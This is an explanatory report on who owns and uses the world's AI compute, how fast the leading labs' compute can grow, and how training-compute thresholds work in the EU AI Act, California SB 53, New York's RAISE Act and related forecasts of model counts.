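Epoch AI used capital spending to check its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. That share was about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding its AI work. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%.

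A company's share of revenue also differs slightly from its share of chips, because the hyperscalers pay less per chip. If they make up half the market and get a 10% discount, each dollar they spend buys

(1 − 0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 1.06

times as many chips as it would at the average price.

Some smaller owners publish more. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), reported having 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 and has since disclosed its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, the chips it had running should have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

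Epoch AI cannot attribute roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips to specific owners, though most of it probably belongs to other neoclouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also notes that some of the computing power it assigns to a technology company may partly belong to outside investors.

The 63% figure for early 2024 is less certain than the 71%. Nvidia had sold most of the chips then in use before the period the analysts studied, so Epoch AI had to extrapolate ownership shares backwards. It's also unclear whether the hyperscalers' share is still rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales grew faster to other customers than to the hyperscalers. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Some of those may belong to Anthropic, which ordered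 $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom.

### Owning and renting

OpenAI rents its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google until 2026, when it added several other suppliers. Among the independent laboratories, only xAI owned most of its chips. SpaceX has since bought xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI.

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The deal moved a large amount of computing power from one frontier laboratory to a competitor without changing who owns the chips.

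Anthropic also wants more control over its hardware. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Anthropic Direct programme, in which partners secure the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the computing power. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years.

A laboratory inside a larger company must share its parent's chips. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, competes for the rest with products such as search and advertising. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

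### How much each laboratory uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power available to the five best-equipped laboratories for research, training and inference. The table uses these estimates for every laboratory except SpaceXAI, for which it replaces 615,000 with the 635,000 given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The last column shows each figure as a share of 16 million, Epoch AI's central estimate of the H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. That is lower than the 20 million sold because new chips take time to install.

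| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |

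Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the operating stock. This supports the conclusion of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The five laboratories probably used less than half of the working chips, though not by a wide margin if installation was slow. If installation took six months instead of three, the operating stock would be only about 12 million chips. Google and Meta would also have fewer working chips, and adjusting the estimates for their laboratories lowers the total for the five from 6.1 million to about 5.7 million, or 47% of the stock. Without that adjustment, the share would be just over half.

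The quality of the evidence varies a lot between laboratories. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Estimating computing power from these figures requires a guess about which chips OpenAI rents. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment need about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million H100s. If the chips were Nvidia's newer GB200s, the same power would provide 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the figure in the table.

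Anthropic's figure depends on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI is a competitor and so not an ideal source, and Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Its spending could be that low if it added much of its capacity late in the year or if its chips are cheaper. Epoch AI also estimates that two Amazon sites alone gave Anthropic 500,000–700,000 H100-equivalents, which makes a total of over a million plausible.

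For Google DeepMind, the calculation is

5.0 million owned × 69% in operation × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.6 million.

The 46% figure is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half of Google's compute, because Google's cloud business also runs Gemini for companies. It assumes that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half. Meta's figure depends on a similar guess, that its laboratory gets about half of the company's chips.

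Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who uses the other 60% or so. Likely uses include recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, models that anyone can download and run, and AI for video, biology and robotics. Part of this share also runs the leading laboratories' models. The table leaves out the chips Microsoft used for selling access to OpenAI's models. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

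### What the laboratories spend

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Revenue has paid for much of this. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. But adding capacity quickly was expensive in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term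 compute*, attributes the loss to $5 billion of short-term rentals of computing power.

Rijo also reports that Anthropic's compute commitments total $895.4 billion. A week earlier, Forlini had calculated $542–567 billion from the original prospectus, and the two totals may not cover the same contracts. Anthropic is not bound to pay either total in full. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice from early 2027, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

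### Why the laboratories' growth has to slow

A laboratory's compute equals its share of the world's stock multiplied by the size of that stock. Its compute can grow faster than the stock only while its share rises, and the share cannot exceed 100%. Once the share reaches that limit, the laboratory's compute can grow only as fast as the industry adds chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18% of the operating stock. If their compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year Epoch AI measured, their share will grow by a factor of about 1.54 a year (4 ÷ 2.6).

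| End of year | World's operating stock (million H100-equivalents) | OpenAI and Anthropic (million) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | 2.9 | 18% |
| 2026 | 42 | 12 | 28% |
| 2027 | 108 | 47 | 43% |
| 2028 | 281 | 188 | 67% |
| 2029 | 731 | 751 | 103% |

The last row is impossible, so at least one of the two growth rates must change before the end of 2029. The change will probably come sooner, because Google, Meta and others won't give up all their chips. If the two companies could get at most half of the stock, they would reach that limit in spring 2028, and their compute would then double about every nine months instead of every six.

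The assumption of fourfold growth looks reasonable for 2026. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the two companies will have spent about $79 billion over the year, 3.4 times as much as in 2025, and newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. The world total is also in line with an older forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027, with use concentrating in the leading laboratories.

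The date of the limit is much less certain than its existence, because it depends on the gap between the laboratories' growth rate and that of the stock. If the laboratories grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, they would take seven years to reach half of the stock. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave an example in which the two laboratories started with 20% of the stock and grew fourfold a year while the stock tripled, reaching about 80% within five years.

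The industry could postpone the limit by producing chips at a faster rate, but that would be very expensive. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Even if chips keep delivering 49% more performance per dollar each year, fourfold annual growth in the stock would eventually require spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029. The hyperscalers' finances are already stretched. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

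Slower growth in a laboratory's total compute doesn't have to slow its largest training runs right away. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A laboratory that raised its largest run's share of compute from a tenth to a half could keep that run growing fivefold a year for about two and a half years after growth in its total compute had slowed to 2.6-fold a year. It would have to use less of its compute for experiments or for serving customers. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at the limit, since chips will keep improving and developers can still train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

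### Few companies to question, but only their records to go on

The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX own about 78% of the world's AI computing power, so a government could cover most of it by requiring records from only seven companies. All seven are American, which gives the US government far more reach than any other government. Chinese companies own only about 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips.

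Outsiders know little about how these companies use their chips. Nobody outside Google can say whether DeepMind has 1 million H100-equivalents or 2.5 million, and the main evidence is the finance chief's remark about "half". Epoch AI isn't sure whether that meant half of the power, the spending or the computing capacity. Google's records could presumably settle the question, but a regulator would need the authority to demand them and some way to check them.

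Rented chips offer one such check, because the cloud company and its customer both have records of the rental. But no single supplier can see everything a customer uses. Anthropic, for example, has built software that spreads its work across several cloud companies and four kinds of chip, so a regulator would have to add up the records of all its suppliers and compare the total with Anthropic's own. Those suppliers aren't impartial, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, competitors and customers.

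The disclosure required by securities law already helps outsiders measure compute. SpaceXAI has one of the narrowest intervals in Epoch AI's table, largely because SpaceX, as a listed company, has to describe its data centres to investors. Anthropic's spending commitments became public because it wanted to sell shares. But these filings are written for investors, so they mostly report money and power capacity. A regulator who wanted to know how much compute went into a particular model would have to ask for the chip-hours used by each job.

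## Which laws use training-compute thresholds, and what do they trigger?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Under all three laws, the developer of a model above the threshold has to disclose more about it, and in the EU the developer also has to test the model and reduce the risks it finds. None of the laws bans a model for exceeding the threshold.

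### The threshold as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that a threshold should only be used to identify models that deserve a closer look. They accept that training compute is a very crude measure of risk, because it predicts a model's capabilities imperfectly and capabilities predict harm imperfectly. But regulators can't examine every model, and training compute lets them choose which ones to examine before any testing is possible. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts it to stay under a threshold usually ends up with a weaker model, whereas a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much less useful.

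Heim and Koessler argue that more burdensome duties should depend on better measures of risk. Training compute is easy to measure but is only a crude indicator of risk, so they would use it to trigger fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and evaluating the model. The evaluation results would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They would also let compute trigger some precautions from the start, such as strong security for the model's weights, provided that the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

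Regulators in other fields use similar filters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the systemic risks it creates. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. Crossing either threshold is a reason to investigate, not proof of harm.

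Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute. A hiring tool trained with little compute can still discriminate, and a small model can still infringe copyright.

The argument depends on regulators carrying out the second stage. If they never examine the models above the threshold, or can't regulate dangerous models below it, the law ends up treating models as dangerous based on training compute alone.

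### Why 10²⁵ and 10²⁶?

Both thresholds reflect how much compute frontier models used when governments set them. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put the training compute of frontier models at between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A lower threshold would have left a wide margin of safety but burdened many developers of harmless models. The EU chose the bottom of the range, 10²⁵, which covered the leading models of the time, including GPT-4. The US order chose the top, 10²⁶. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large, so the order was aimed at future models, whose capabilities are the hardest to predict.

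The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the EU threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training a model at that scale costs tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler estimate a much lower cost of $7 million. They assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and their figure implies that the chips run at about 72% of their peak 16-bit speed. At the more usual utilisation of 30–50%, training would cost $10–17 million at the same rental price. Even that cost would have kept most university groups and small companies below the threshold.

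Neither number marks a point where models are known to become dangerous. Heim and Koessler say the risk from models at any given level of compute is highly uncertain.

The US order had a second threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Specialised biological tools generally take about a hundred times less compute to train than general-purpose models, so the main threshold would have missed them. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good filter for these tools, because data quality matters more and training them takes so little compute that a low threshold could cover many research groups.

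### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU applies two compute thresholds to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, because it performs only one task.

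Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act classifies such a model as having "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could do to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

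**Notification.** A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The deadline can fall before training is complete, because the Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before they start the main pre-training run. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking its compute in case later training pushes the total over.

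**Rebuttal.** The developer can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than the leading models. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue unless and until the Commission agrees. The Commission won't accept added safeguards as proof that a model poses no systemic risk, because it regards them as a way to manage that risk.

Rebuttal should become easier for a given model as the frontier advances, because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been close to the frontier in 2023, when GPT-4 came out. That is about a fortieth of the compute used to train Grok 4, now the largest publicly known training run.

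The developer of a model above the threshold must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack. These duties last as long as the model is in use. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the rules for ordinary general-purpose models, but the European Commission confirms that they get no exemption if the model has systemic risk.

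The duty to reduce risks seems to go further than a first filter should. Heim and Koessler think it can still fit their approach if the detailed rules make the required safeguards depend on evaluation results. Those details are in a voluntary code of practice. Developers that don't sign it must show compliance in another way, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. Formal technical standards would give developers a legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

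The Commission can place a model below the compute threshold in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the number of users. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

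Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean training on about 5 trillion more tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

### Changing the number, and the 2026 amendments

The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. *Article 51* requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and allows it to add benchmarks and other indicators. It would make these changes through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and national governments can block.

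France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. An internal Commission note listed reviewing the threshold as a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

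The EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it set a date of August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The consolidated text of Article 51, dated 27 July 2026, still has the 10²⁵ threshold.

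### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish developers that ignored them until 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

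The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

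### The revoked US order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about any model they were training or planning to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of any red-teaming (adversarial testing). The order didn't require these tests, but Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to push companies to do them, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

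The order instructed the Commerce Department to define the thresholds and update them regularly, so the original numbers were meant to be provisional. Its thresholds were set in "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler prefer the broader wording because developers may not always train models with floating-point arithmetic.

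### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

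The law adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This is close to Heim and Koessler's two stages, except that each company chooses its own capability thresholds for the second stage. These developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

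The revenue condition exempts small companies from the most demanding duties, even if they train a very large model. It also makes the safety framework optional for a company that has raised a lot of money but doesn't yet have much revenue.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue condition. Large developers have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

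Federal law could pre-empt, or override, both state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override many of them. The order could not overturn any state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a successful court challenge.

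### How the rules compare

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as a guide | Generates text, speech, images or video and can do many tasks | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer can rebut the presumption | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
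| US executive order, general models | 10²⁶ operations | None | Reports on training plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US executive order, biological models | 10²³ operations | Trained mainly on biological sequence data | Same as for general models | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Transparency and incident reports, plus a safety framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
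| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Safety framework, incident reports | Start date January 2027 |

The state thresholds are ten times the EU's, so some models exceed only the EU's. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below California's. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, exceeds both. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 are below California's threshold, although they are widely used.

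Penalties differ much more. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The EU could fine a company with four such quarters up to about $2 billion.

The EU's threshold is also easier to update than California's. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

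South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to manage the risks of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set by an implementing decree. An early draft of a Chinese AI law listed training compute among the criteria for identifying "critical AI". Britain has no compute threshold, and its AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers.

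Regulators still rely on developers to report their own training compute. As of April 2026, neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to verify those figures or detect undeclared training runs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The AI Office can now ask for a developer's records, but it first needs a reason to suspect that a model is missing from its list.

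## What happens to a fixed threshold as compute grows?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, and a shrinking share of them are frontier models. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold set at the compute of the largest run will equal 1/5 of the largest run's compute after one year, 1/25 after two years and 1/125 after three.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has fallen further behind the largest training runs. It was half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4, released 28 months later. Between those two models, training compute at the frontier grew about fourfold a year.

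Training at the threshold gets cheaper over time. If the cost per operation keeps falling by 30% a year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP that cost $10–17 million in 2024 will cost about $3–6 million in 2027. Models from smaller companies then start to cross the threshold, and so do the leading developers' cheaper models.

### Forecasting the number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed various thresholds by the end of each year through 2028. It projects how much compute the world will use for AI and then divides it among models of different sizes.

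For the growth of total compute, they had two conflicting figures. A forecast based on chip production and use gave 3.4 times a year, while the compute used to train the models in Epoch AI's database had grown 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1 times a year.

They assume that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other work. Nobody knows the true split, and in one Epoch AI model, training's share in 2024 was 90%.

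The size of the largest run depends on its share of the year's training compute. GPT-3 used 46% of the total in 2020, but the largest model of 2022 used only 15%. Kumar and Manning vary the share between 5% and 50%. At most two developers could train a model of that size if the share were 50%, and at most twenty could if it were 5%.

The next task is to estimate how much compute goes to smaller models. In 2023, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Models with at least a tenth of its compute took about 90% of the year's total, and models with between a hundredth and a tenth took about 9%. Other years are similar, with each tenfold step down in model size getting roughly a tenth as much compute. Each model on the lower step also needs only about a tenth as much, so every step has room for about the same number of models. The simulation fills each step with randomly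 chosen models until the step's compute runs out, and repeats the whole process 1,000 times with different inputs.

The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
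| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The total number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP grows faster each year, but more slowly than an exponential. In the forecast, about 15 new models a year are within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute. The largest model's compute grows 4.1 times a year, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude, so each year should bring about nine more new models above a fixed threshold than the year before (0.6 × 15). The forecast's medians fit this well, with 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

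### The forecasts against later counts

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. In 2024, which is a fairer test, the median forecast was 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch AI's database had 24, although the forecasters had set the year's largest model to its estimated size in advance.

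By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Its list from the same year had 33 models, which was already within the forecast's range for December.

The evidence for 2026 is much weaker. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance blog, says Epoch AI counted about 12 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in late April and more than 30 in early May. Developers can't have released 18 such models in a fortnight, and Epoch AI had already counted 30 a year earlier, so the blog may have mixed up two lists. If the true number were still in the thirties, the forecast of 77 by the end of the year would be far too high, but the blog is too weak a source to show that.

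There is better reason to doubt the forecast of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year fell below that level. One company's models don't determine the total, but Anthropic is among the developers with the most compute, so the total now looks more likely to fall in the lower half of the 12–38 interval than in the upper half.

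Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of models directly from the 18% yearly growth in notable models with known training compute, whereas in Kumar and Manning's forecast the number depends on how much compute there is to share out. Epoch AI projects the training compute of the largest run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time, which together give growth of 4.6 times a year. It assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that level much as it has been since 2010.

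Epoch AI's median projection is about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026, 30 at the start of 2027, 80 at the start of 2028 and over 200 at the start of 2030. The first two figures are close to Kumar and Manning's 7 and 24, but the third is well above their 47. Epoch AI also ran two more extreme scenarios. It projects 61 models by 2030 if investment stalls and only one or two developers stay at the frontier, and 528 if investors fund a trillion-dollar cluster and many developers keep up.

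Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their early agreement supports them less than it would if their data were independent. Erben and colleagues made their own projection for three dates up to August 2026, with intervals that ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The low end was below the number Epoch AI had already counted in April 2025, and the high end is too high to help plan a regulator's staffing.

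### Why published counts disagree

Some lists include only notable models, while others try to include all models. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. The two kinds of list differ little near the frontier, where almost every model is notable, but they differ more as the frontier moves further above a threshold. A list of notable models will therefore miss a larger share of the models above 10²⁵ FLOP as their number grows.

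Anyone compiling a list also has to deal with models whose developers disclose nothing. Epoch AI's 2025 list would have been less than a third as long if it had included only models with high-precision estimates.

The number of models above a threshold also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI's projections count training runs. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so the projections count the two as one model. A regulator that counted every released variant separately would get a higher number.

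All of these figures differ from the number of models that the EU has to supervise. Kumar and Manning point out that some models are available only in China and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. The forecasts also still count models that developers have withdrawn, though the Act's duties end when a model is no longer in use. But companies that modify a model can become responsible for the modified version, which would add to the total.

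### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Whether a threshold should rise as compute grows depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues think it should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a threshold with that purpose has to rise as those models use more compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes national and international AI institutions, also describes the 10²⁶ threshold as meant to rise so that it affects only a few systems.

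A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of capability would have to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. Epoch AI cites estimates of this improvement ranging from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. After three years, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take between 7 × 10²² and 2 × 10²⁴. Lowering the threshold to match would bring in hundreds of models, many of them old and harmless. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other legal powers to deal with capable small models.

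### Keeping the number

Leaving the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP gives developers the most certainty, since they know years ahead which rules will apply to a training run. It also keeps older models covered, which matters because a model that can help attackers break into computer systems keeps that ability after better models come out, although defenders may catch up. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can withdraw it.

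A fixed threshold increases the regulator's workload as compute grows. The unit that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast would give it about one new model per staff member in 2026, and four for every three in 2028. Developers have to evaluate their own models, so the unit doesn't need to test each one from scratch, but its staff still have to read the reports and decide which to question.

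The Commission would also have more rebuttals to decide. More of the models just above the threshold would be far behind the frontier, so more developers would have grounds to rebut the presumption.

Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could hire more staff and make the duties lighter for less risky models. For instance, the Act could require developers to notify the Commission at 10²⁵ FLOP but to carry out the full set of evaluations only at a higher level. Reading another notification takes little time, so the regulator could keep track of older models without being overwhelmed. Splitting the duties this way would require amending the Act, however, because the Commission can change the thresholds and indicators on its own but not the duties attached to them.

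### Raising it from time to time

Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. At current growth rates, frontier training compute roughly doubles in six months, so the regulator would have to allow for that growth when setting each new threshold.

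Raising the threshold tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, would reduce the workload temporarily. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 17 new models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, about the number that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine, and 34 will in 2028. The forecast total above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2028 is 81, slightly more than the total above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026, so the higher threshold would delay the growth in the total by about two years.

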